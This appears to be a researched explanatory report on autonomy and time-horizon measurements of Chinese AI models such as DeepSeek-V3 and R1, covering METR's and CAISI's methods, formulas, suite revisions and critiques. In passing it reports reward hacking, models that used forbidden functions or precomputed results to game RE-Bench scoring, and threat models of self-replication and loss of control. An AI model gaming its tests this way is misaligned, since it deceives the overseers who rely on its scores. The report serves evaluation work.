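# Autonomy and Time-Horizon Measurements of Chinese Frontier AI Models

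## The models, the evaluators and the basic terms

Autonomy measurements test how much computer work an AI model can finish without human help. Since early 2025, outside evaluators, most of them American, have run such tests on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) and Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models). Most of these models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Evaluators can therefore test them without asking the developer.

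Evaluators report their findings in several units. The simplest is the percentage of tasks a model solved. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a model has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. Some evaluators combine many tests into a single ability score, or convert scores into a lag, the number of months by which one group of models trails another. Published estimates for the same model can differ by months, and much of the disagreement comes from how each evaluator set up its tests.

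### How a model becomes an agent

A language model by itself turns text into more text. If a chatbot were asked to rewrite a small command-line program in another programming language while keeping its behavior the same, it would print a whole new program, which might never run because of a missing bracket. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, built a private test called PortBench from tasks of this kind, and CAISI (2026) used it to evaluate the model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

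An evaluator turns a model into an agent by running it in a loop. Software around the model sends it the task and a list of permitted actions. The model replies with a command, such as one that lists the files in a folder. The software runs the command, adds the output to the record of the session and sends the record back to the model. The model then opens the source file, writes a first translation, tries to compile it, gets an error message, edits the faulty line and compiles again. It runs the old and new programs on the same input, finds that the outputs differ, and keeps fixing the translation until it submits its work or reaches a limit. A separate program scores the result.

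The scaffold is the software around the model. Some people call it a "harness", as The Straits Times does in *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026). CAISI tested V4 Pro with a version of ReAct, a plain loop in which the model thinks, acts and reads the output. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research nonprofit, used a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe for its tests of DeepSeek's models in early 2025. According to METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), Triframe has the model write one plan at each step, then three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it. The model grades all six commands twice, on a scale from −2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average.

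A low score can come from a weak model or from a scaffold that doesn't suit the model. Elicitation means adjusting the scaffold, prompts and settings so that a test shows what the model can do. METR does this on a separate set of development tasks before running the test tasks, so that the adjustments aren't fitted to the test itself. Elicitation has no natural end point because, as METR concedes, nobody can prove that a better technique doesn't exist. A low score is therefore weaker evidence about a model than a high one.

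Evaluators also cap how much text an agent may use. Models read and write in tokens, fragments that average somewhat less than an English word, and an agent uses many of them because it rereads a growing record at every step. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports a limit of 2 million tokens and ten hours for each run of DeepSeek-V3. A few weeks later, METR allowed DeepSeek-R1 8 million tokens in the same ten hours. CAISI gave V4 Pro 500,000 tokens for one set of software repairs and 1 million for PortBench and for a set of hacking puzzles, but it weights tokens in its own way, so its limits are not directly comparable with METR's.

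Downloaded weights are only files, so an evaluator also needs hardware that can run the model. Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a desktop computer. The inference provider is the company or server that runs the model for the evaluator, and a wrong setting there can make the model score below its real ability. METR ran R1 through Fireworks, an American hosting company, because it did not want its tasks to end up in DeepSeek's training data. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR now looks for a provider that gives stable, correct output and keeps no copy of the data. CAISI instead ran V4 Pro's weights itself on cloud graphics processors. To rule out configuration errors, it first reproduced a score that DeepSeek had published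 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

### Contamination and held-out tests

METR's caution about hosting concerns contamination, the leaking of test tasks into training data. A model that was trained on the test questions may repeat memorized answers, which makes its score a poor measure of how it would handle new work. This can happen unintentionally, because developers train on huge collections of web text that can include public benchmarks.

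Evaluators can look for contamination by changing the questions. To check whether DeepSeek-V3 had memorised GPQA-Diamond, METR had another model reword every question without changing its meaning. It also obtained 18 questions that GPQA's creators had held back from publication. A model should do about as well on the reworded and unpublished questions as on the originals if it can work out the answers, and worse if it has memorised the public wording.

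A held-out benchmark, whose owner never publishes the tasks, is a more lasting defence. Most of METR's groups of tasks are private, and so is PortBench. CAISI also uses a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark that is labelled "semi-private" because a limited number of third parties may have seen them.

### What autonomy means in these tests

Autonomy here means finishing a multi-step computer task unaided. METR picks tasks that no model can answer in a single reply, so a model must plan, use tools through a command line and react to the results. The tasks in its early-2025 suites would take a human expert from about five minutes to about eight hours.

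This definition does not involve intention. A person chose the task, the tools and the stopping rule, so a model that rewrites a program without help has shown competence at an assigned job. Autonomy in this sense also differs from running time. METR's FAQ on time horizons explains that a two-hour task is one that takes a skilled human two hours, and that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent earns no credit for running a long time without making progress.

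Evaluators track this ability because a very capable agent might speed up the development of its own successors by carrying out AI research, replicate (copy itself to other computers and keep itself running there), or conduct cyberattacks. METR also includes ordinary software engineering tasks in its suites, on the theory that a lack of general competence at long tasks is what limits models in all three areas. METR designed its tasks to be easier than the real activities, so failure on them is reassuring, but success doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

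Open weights make the question somewhat more urgent. A company that serves a model from its own computers can watch for abuse and update its safeguards. As Inc. Russia notes in an article on DeepSeek's safety policy, the company largely loses that control once other people run the model on their own machines.

### The models

The table lists the Chinese models relevant to the measurements and the newer releases that had overtaken them by December 2026. The DeepSeek dates come from the running list of releases in the company's developer documentation (DeepSeek, 2025). GLM-5.2, from a fourth company, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), is included for comparison. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* called it the most capable Chinese-trained model at its release.

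| Model | Developer | Release | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 26 December 2024 | General chat model |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | Reasoning model: writes out a chain of thought before answering |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | DeepSeek | 25 March 2025 | Update of V3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 28 May 2025 | Update of R1 |
| Qwen models in METR's mid-2025 tests | Alibaba | By June 2025 | METR published on 27 June 2025 |
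| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | Predecessor of K2 Thinking |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 21 August 2025 | Further update on 22 September |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 6 November 2025 | Reasoning model |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1 December 2025 | Experimental version on 29 September |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 24 April 2026 (preview) | General release on 13 August |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 13 June 2026 | Open weights |
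| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | Weights on 27 July |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 3 August 2026 | 2.4 trillion parameters |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 10 September 2026 | Revised version on 17 October |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | October 2026 | Moonshot promised weights by 4 November |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 16 November 2026 | Closed weights |

The four-digit suffixes in DeepSeek's model names are dates. R1-0528 is the 28 May version of R1 and has different weights from the January version, so a score for one doesn't apply to the other. Likewise, CAISI's scores for V4 Pro apply to the version it tested in April 2026, not to the general release that DeepSeek declared months later.

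"Release" can also mean either the announcement of a model or the publication of its weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, as SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) reported that day. It published the weights on 27 July, according to Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*. For those eleven days people were calling K3 an open-weight model although nobody outside the company could download it. In October Moonshot similarly described K3.1 Pro as open-weight while still promising the files for November, as reported in The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Eleven days make little difference to a lag of many months, but an evaluator who will only send private tasks to a model on hardware it trusts has to wait for the weights.

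New models arrive faster than evaluators can test them. Zhipu had already moved on to GLM-5.3 by September 2026, when DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash and claimed it beat Zhipu's model, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026).

### The evaluators

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which Beth Barnes founded in 2022. It takes no payment for evaluations and raises donations instead, as in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). In METR's *Evaluation reports*, a dated list of its work up to November 2025, every entry for an OpenAI or Anthropic model carries the word "Partnership", but the entries for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and the mid-2025 tests of DeepSeek and Qwen all read "No company involvement". METR tested these Chinese models with the same access as any member of the public, though it also used its own private tasks.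 Kimi K2 Thinking has no entry of its own in the list, but METR added it to its online chart of time horizons on 19 November 2025.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the US Department of Commerce. It is thus an agency of one of the two countries being compared, though its published methods allow some checking. For V4 Pro, it used the model's weights and DeepSeek's recommended settings, and it says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

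The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government's science and technology department and tests advanced models, some of them before release by agreement with the developers. It created Inspect, the open-source testing software that supplied CAISI's agent for V4 Pro. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research group that collects benchmark results, runs some tests itself and combines the scores into one index. A table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists each model's release date, country and whether its weights are open. Epoch doesn't need developers' cooperation for this work because it can use public models and published scores.

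### Country, openness and release

News stories about "the gap with China" often run together three comparisons that have different answers.

Comparing Chinese with American models means sorting them by the developer's home country. CAISI does this in its main chart for V4 Pro, which compares the most capable publicly released US models with the most capable publicly released Chinese ones, whether or not the weights are open.

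The division between open-weight and closed models does not match the division between Chinese and American ones. The American company OpenAI has published the weights of a model called gpt-oss. Alibaba withheld those of Qwen4-Max, though it promised smaller open versions, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) presents this as a break with earlier Qwen flagships, but Epoch AI's table already lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as closed. METR framed its early-2025 findings on DeepSeek as a comparison of "frontier open-weight models" with the best models of any kind. Because the open models in question were Chinese, readers at the time could treat that as a statement about China without going far wrong. By late 2026 that reading had become risky. CAISI's evaluation of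 Kimi K2 Thinking compares the model separately with the Chinese frontier and with the worldwide open-weight frontier.

DeepSeek has since written this distinction into its policy of 3 December 2026, which sorts new models into three levels separately for each area of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of human control. A model that trails the best open-weight models in an area needs only standard checks before release. A model that matches them but trails the best closed models also needs a further risk assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee. If a model matches the best closed models in even one dangerous area, DeepSeek must show a sufficient margin of safety before it publishes the weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) adds that DeepSeek will decide separately on access through its website, so it could sell public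 access to a future model without publishing the weights.

The last comparison is between released and unreleased models. METR had access to some American models before their release. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (METR, 2025) describes its pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR had no such access to DeepSeek's models, and published its evaluations of V3 about seven weeks after release and of R1 about six weeks after. Nearly all the published comparisons of Chinese and American models therefore concern released models. The lag between released models understates the gap between what the companies have internally if American companies hold finished models longer before release, and overstates it if Chinese companies do.

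## What a time horizon is and how it is calculated

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. It is calculated from the model's passes and failures on many tasks. METR's researchers Kwa, West and colleagues proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because ordinary benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty. Most older models score zero on a test hard enough for this year's best model, and every new model gets full marks on a test that suits the older ones. Human working time is a scale long enough for both. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, has a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o1 has one of about 39 minutes.

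### Timing people on the tasks

METR's original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are single steps that take people one to thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from HCAST and take from one minute to thirty hours. In one of these, which takes about an hour, people work out conversion rules from examples and write a Python script that uses them to convert data from one format to another. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are machine learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each.

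For most of the longer tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They work in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR records their screens to prevent cheating. METR pays them bonuses for succeeding and for working faster than the other professionals.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts only. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes 120, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. If METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length. On RE-Bench, each person instead gets the full eight hours to score as high as possible, and an agent passes if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours.

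### Fitting the curve

The agent then attempts every task several times, eight in the original paper and six in METR's more recent description. METR marks each run as a pass or a failure. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where the agent exploits the scoring program to get points without doing the task.

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR summarises the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that starts near 100% for very short tasks and sinks towards zero for very long ones. If t is the length of a task, the predicted chance of success p is

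p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The curve has two unknowns, h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope is β. Each doubling of task length divides the agent's odds of success by e^β, so a larger β means a steeper drop. METR's formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. The base-2 version, which makes β a slope per doubling, follows *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). Each model is fitted separately, using the h and β that make its observed passes and failures most probable.

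Some tasks are near-copies of each other, such as a small crossword and a slightly larger one. METR groups these into families and gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. A family of sixteen crosswords therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of sixteen times.

Once the curve is fitted, METR can read off the horizon for any success rate. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are four to one, which works out as

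80% horizon = h / 2^(1.386/β)

where 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4.

A hypothetical model A has a 50% horizon of 35 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. Dividing 1.386, the log-odds of 80% success, by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 halvings below 35 minutes, or about 7 minutes. This fivefold difference is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

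A hypothetical model B has a shorter 50% horizon than model A, at 28 minutes, but a slope of 1.0. Its 80% horizon is about 11 minutes, which is longer than model A's.

| Task length | Model A: predicted success | Model B: predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 84% | 92% |
| 10 minutes | 75% | 82% |
| 20 minutes | 62% | 62% |
| 35 minutes | 50% | 42% |
| 70 minutes | 35% | 21% |
| 140 minutes | 23% | 9% |

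B suits someone who needs short jobs done reliably, and A suits someone who can discard failed attempts at long jobs. With real models, it is harder to tell whether such a reversal is genuine. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) gave all models the same slope, which predicted results on unseen task families better than separate slopes did. Nguyen and Fithian found the same on eleven of their twelve measures of accuracy. With a shared slope, models always rank in the same order at 80% as at 50%. So if two models swap places between the two charts, noise in the slopes may be the cause.

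The 80% horizon also depends on how a model does on much longer tasks, because the curve has only two unknowns and can't bend separately at its top and bottom. If a model starts to solve a few very long tasks, its curve gets flatter, which can lower its 80% horizon even though it hasn't got worse at anything. METR's Thomas Kwa points this out in a January note on the measure's limitations (METR (2026)). He also explains that there is no 99% horizon because measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

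### The error bars

METR uses a bootstrap to estimate how much a horizon depends on the particular tasks in the suite. The bootstrap repeats the calculation many times on random redraws of the data. Each repetition first draws task families, some more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks from those families and selects runs of those tasks, and fits the curve again. The published interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

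These intervals have historically extended about a factor of two in each direction. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model from the American company Anthropic, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. The intervals also don't account for errors in the human times.

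Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the individual horizon values, because all the models face the same tasks. A suite with unusually hard tasks lowers every model's horizon.

### What the number does and doesn't mean

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can run unattended for two hours, because agents often write code in one go and look fewer things up than people do. Doing many short jobs in a row doesn't give an agent a long horizon either. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one. Its main example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

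The 50% is also an average over tasks with very different success rates. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for most tasks of this length, trying again wouldn't change the outcome. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across all 26 models in METR's data. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs all passed or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

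A horizon is an even poorer guide to the share of a job that an agent could do. METR's hired professionals start each task without knowing the project, like a freelancer or a new employee. When Kwa and colleagues took five real problems from one of METR's own code repositories, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but fell well short of what the maintainers' times would predict. An agent with an eight-hour horizon might therefore be matching work that an experienced insider does in a morning. The horizon also applies only to software and research tasks. METR's follow-up work found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight.

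### Versions 1.0 and 1.1

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original suite, now called Time Horizon 1.0, with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, many of them because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was easy to exploit. The new suite has 228 tasks. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, which made only a small difference.

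The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of these under timed conditions, so the other lengths are estimates.

METR recalculated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The table gives some of the 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
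| GPT-4 1106 (2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

GPT-5's measured horizon rose by more than an hour between versions 1.0 and 1.1, although the model had not changed. Comparing one model's 1.0 value with another's 1.1 value can therefore create a false gap or hide a real one. METR first published its horizons for DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models in 2025, on version 1.0, so they should be compared with American values from the same version. The new suite also steepened the trend, shortening the doubling time of the best horizon since 2023 from 165 days in version 1.0 to 131 days in version 1.1.

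A few weeks later METR found a mistake in its calculation. The fitting program penalized steep slopes to keep fitted values from becoming extreme (a standard technique called regularization), but the penalty was so strong that it made every curve too shallow. Most of a strong model's results lie on the high part of the curve, so flattening the curve moves its 50% point to longer tasks. For weak models, it moves that point to shorter tasks. METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The 1.1 values in the table predate the correction.

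### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

METR's February 2026 progress report described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that few of its tasks were still too hard for the best models (METR, 2026). No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, and few are close to that length. When a model passes most of the long tasks, there is hardly any data on where its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

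Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but it sometimes failed very easy tasks. In its March analysis, METR recalculated the horizon, counting every failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. The horizon fell to about 9 hours because the fitted curve became steeper. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

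METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026 and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. A value such as 20 hours is best read as very long and beyond what these tasks can measure.

That limit applies only to the 1.1 suite. On 20 November 2026, METR released a further update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

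Even with longer tasks, it would be unclear what a given increase in horizon means. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. The similar difficulty may be partly because people doing 5-to-15-minute tasks spend a quarter to three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit, as Kwa and colleagues saw in recordings. For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly coincide with METR's.

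### Objections and METR's replies

In 2025 the leading models had horizons of between one and four hours, and only 14 tasks in METR's original data were of that length. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that 14 tasks are too few to support large conclusions, including comparisons of the US with China and of closed with open models. METR concedes much of this. A co-author of the paper, replying under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said that the team had made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars. Kwa added in his January note that the shortage of tasks over two hours was becoming a real problem. He defended the paper on the grounds that it was mainly about the long-run trend, which covers such a wide range, from seconds to hours, that errors for individual models barely change it.

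This is a good defence of the trend, but it is much less useful for comparing models released a few months apart, which is what most readers want when they ask how far behind a Chinese model is. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that even GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released fifteen months apart, have overlapping intervals. This objection goes a little too far, because two models that took the same test can differ clearly even when their intervals overlap. But Kwa himself sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A severalfold gap on the same version of the suite is much harder to attribute to chance.

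The human times are also uncertain. Each task typically has about four attempts, many of which fail, and Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of task lengths in version 1.1 as expert values without usable timing data. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, while hiring people unfamiliar with the project makes tasks look longer than they would be for an insider. METR's rough correction for random noise cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%, though METR warns against relying on that figure.

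Kwa replies that random errors hardly affect the doubling time when task lengths differ by a factor of about 10,000. He also reports a colleague's concern that this may not hold for recent progress, because most of the longest tasks lack human times. If every length is wrong by the same proportion, the error cancels out in a comparison between two models. The comparison is distorted more if METR has misjudged only the long tasks, because those matter mainly for the stronger model.

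The tasks are also tidy. Each has clear instructions, a program that scores the result, and a setting that mostly stays still while the agent works, and none involves cooperating with anyone. Kwa and colleagues checked the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. The average task had about 3 and none had more than 8, while they estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional kind lowered the success rate by roughly 8 percentage points beyond what the task's length would predict. However, agents had improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, and METR's case depends on this finding. Horizons may overstate what agents can do in real work but still correctly show how fast they are improving.

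Naam disputes the second half of that in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026). He cites OpenAI's data on its own internal work, where the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. But he compares this data with extrapolations of METR's chart, so his evidence counts more against extending the trend than against the horizons METR had already measured. The November update partly supports his general point. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

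The last objection concerns reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve models. A model attempts problems repeatedly, and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works best where a program can do the scoring, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that all of METR's tasks can be scored this way. *How to game the METR plot* adds that METR publishes each task's topic, so a developer could train on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

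METR protects its test mainly by keeping about 85% of the suite private. For most models, the 50% horizon changes by only 5–10% when METR leaves out the public tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, dropping from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the public RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. Keeping tasks private prevents models from memorising the answers, but developers can still build thousands of exercises that resemble the test. Kwa accepts this, and writes that METR would have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies do to make automatically scored tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities at all, which is hard.

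## METR's tests of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

METR published its results for DeepSeek-V3 on 12 February 2025 and for DeepSeek-R1 on 5 March. V3 had a 50% time horizon of about 30 minutes and R1 had one of about 35 minutes, both shorter than those of the best American models of late 2024. DeepSeek has since replaced both models several times, so the figures describe only early 2025. The results are still worth examining in detail because R1, oddly, was far better than V3 at programming contests but hardly any better at working through a task alone.

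### The general autonomy tests

V3 attempted 83 tasks. Seven were the machine learning problems of RE-Bench, and the other 76 were tasks that METR had already used on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. V3's 30 minutes put it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and clearly ahead of OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o. It was behind o1, and also behind a second model that Anthropic released in October 2024 and again named Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (In *METR Updates & Research Directions*, a talk about METR's work, Beth Barnes asks Anthropic to please fix its naming schemes.)

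Before testing R1, METR revised the suite. It removed several tasks that had bugs or erratic scoring, gave each task its own pass mark instead of a uniform 0.8, and stopped using some of its less rigorous human completion times. That left 76 tasks, including RE-Bench. On this suite, R1's horizon was slightly over 35 minutes, a little above o1-preview's and far below the October Claude's.

METR also recalculated V3's horizon on the revised suite and got slightly under 33 minutes. V3 hadn't changed, so the extra two or three minutes came entirely from changes to the test. R1's lead over V3 is about the same size, and METR saw an even smaller gap with a different set of tasks, so it is safest to call the two models tied.

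| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Report published | 12 February 2025 | 5 March 2025 |
| Tasks | 83 | 76 |
| Tasks with no successful timed attempt by a hired expert | 12 | 18 |
| 50% horizon in its own report | Slightly over 30 minutes | Slightly over 35 minutes |
| 50% horizon on the revised suite | Slightly under 33 minutes | Slightly over 35 minutes |
| Nearest American model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | o1-preview (September 2024) |
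| RE-Bench, compared with human experts | 24th percentile at 8 hours | 28th percentile at 16 hours |

At an 80% success rate, no American or Chinese model in either report had a horizon above 20 minutes. The horizons in these reports are not comparable with those in Time Horizon 1.0 or 1.1, because the early suites were less than half the size of the 170-task suite used for version 1.0. Their shortest tasks also took people about five minutes, while the later suite includes tasks that take a few seconds.

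V3 also passed METR's check for memorised answers on GPQA-Diamond. Its score was about the same on the reworded questions and about 10% better on the 18 unpublished ones. So V3 probably had the scientific knowledge that DeepSeek's published scores implied, and its weakness was in acting on a computer.

### RE-Bench

RE-Bench measures skill at AI research. In each problem, the agent gets a working program and has to improve it by running experiments. In one example, which Barnes gives in *METR Updates & Research Directions*, the agent has to build a masked language model, which fills in missing words, without using division or exponentiation. The restriction is there to stop a model from reciting a standard tutorial.

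METR scores the result on a scale where 0 is the program as supplied and 1 is a reference solution that an expert developed over much more than eight hours. For comparison, 61 people with professional machine learning experience made 71 eight-hour attempts and averaged 0.64. METR recruited them from its staff's contacts, its job applicants, and graduate students, and let them use AI assistants, which it had forbidden in the general tests. It asked them to get a good score within two hours and the best possible score within eight, and says that aiming for both may have lowered their scores at each point.

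The agents used their time differently from the people. METR restarted the DeepSeek models every 30 minutes and kept only the best result, a method known as best-of-k, where k is the number of runs. An eight-hour budget therefore allowed 16 runs, and a 16-hour budget allowed 32. METR chose 30 minutes after a little experimentation and a look at how other models had done with runs of different lengths.

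Repetition helps a model whose results vary a lot. If a single run has a probability q of reaching some score, the probability that at least one of k runs reaches it is

1 − (1 − q)^k

With a hypothetical q of 5%, the chance is 56% after 16 runs and 81% after 32. The method also gives an agent with 32 tries more chances to get lucky than a person with one. METR left one of the seven problems out of this comparison because an agent could do well on it by happening to pick good numbers.

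With eight hours, V3 did about as well as a 24th-percentile expert given the same time. R1 reached the 28th percentile with 16 hours, but this doesn't show that it improved on V3, because it had twice the time. No expert worked for 16 hours, so METR simulated the human results for that comparison by taking the better of two experts' eight-hour results.

The two reports are inconsistent about how the DeepSeek models compared with GPT-4o. The summary of the V3 report puts V3 very slightly above GPT-4o, but its results section puts V3 below. The R1 report describes R1 as comparable to GPT-4o in the summary and worse in the results. The results paragraphs are identical except for the model's name, so METR may have carried the text over from one report to the other. The claim that each model needed 16 hours to match what o1 did in one hour comes from the same paragraph, so it deserves some caution.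 Both reports place the DeepSeek models far behind o1 and the October Claude. METR concluded that neither model could do enough research alone to speed up progress in AI algorithms significantly.

METR also checked some of the RE-Bench runs for cheating. Other models had occasionally used forbidden functions or stored results in advance so that their code seemed to run faster than it did. METR noticed no such cheating by V3 or R1.

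### Why reasoning helped so little

METR called it striking that R1's chain of thought made so little difference to its results on METR's tests, because DeepSeek had reported very large gains elsewhere. The table combines METR's time horizons with the scores that *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) reports for DeepSeek's models.

| Test | What it involves | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming contest problems | 36.2% | 65.9% |
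| Codeforces | Programming contests; percentile among human competitors | 58.7 | 96.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software projects | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several programming languages | 49.6% | 53.3% |
| METR's revised suite | Autonomous tasks; 50% horizon | Under 33 minutes | Over 35 minutes |

The gains shrink as the work gets closer to ordinary software engineering. Even the seven-point gain on SWE-bench Verified may be weak evidence about autonomy, because DeepSeek obtained those scores with Agentless, a system that takes the model through a fixed procedure instead of letting it choose its next step.

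Memorisation is unlikely to explain the contest results, because the LiveCodeBench problems date from August 2024 to January 2025 and the base model's knowledge cutoff is July 2024. DeepSeek made both V3 and R1 from that base model, so most of the difference between them should come from the later training.

That training was mainly reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For each question, the model wrote 16 complete responses. A program compared a maths answer with the known solution, or ran a piece of code on test cases, and gave each response a reward. The training then strengthened responses that did better than the rest of their group, using the score

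A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r is the reward for one response. If 4 of 16 responses are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response then gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. (This leaves out smaller refinements, such as a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format.)

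In this scheme, the model gets credit for thinking at length and then giving a correct answer. It doesn't open files, run commands or read error messages along the way, so it gets no practice at deciding what to do after a command fails. R1 therefore practised the skill that programming contests test, but not the one that METR's tasks require.

Guo and colleagues give much the same explanation for R1's modest software engineering scores. Testing changes to a large program takes so long that it slows training, so they had used little reinforcement learning on such work. They also acknowledge that R1 was weak at producing structured output and couldn't use tools such as search engines and calculators. METR's result is less surprising given these limitations, because an agent issues its commands as structured output and does everything through tools.

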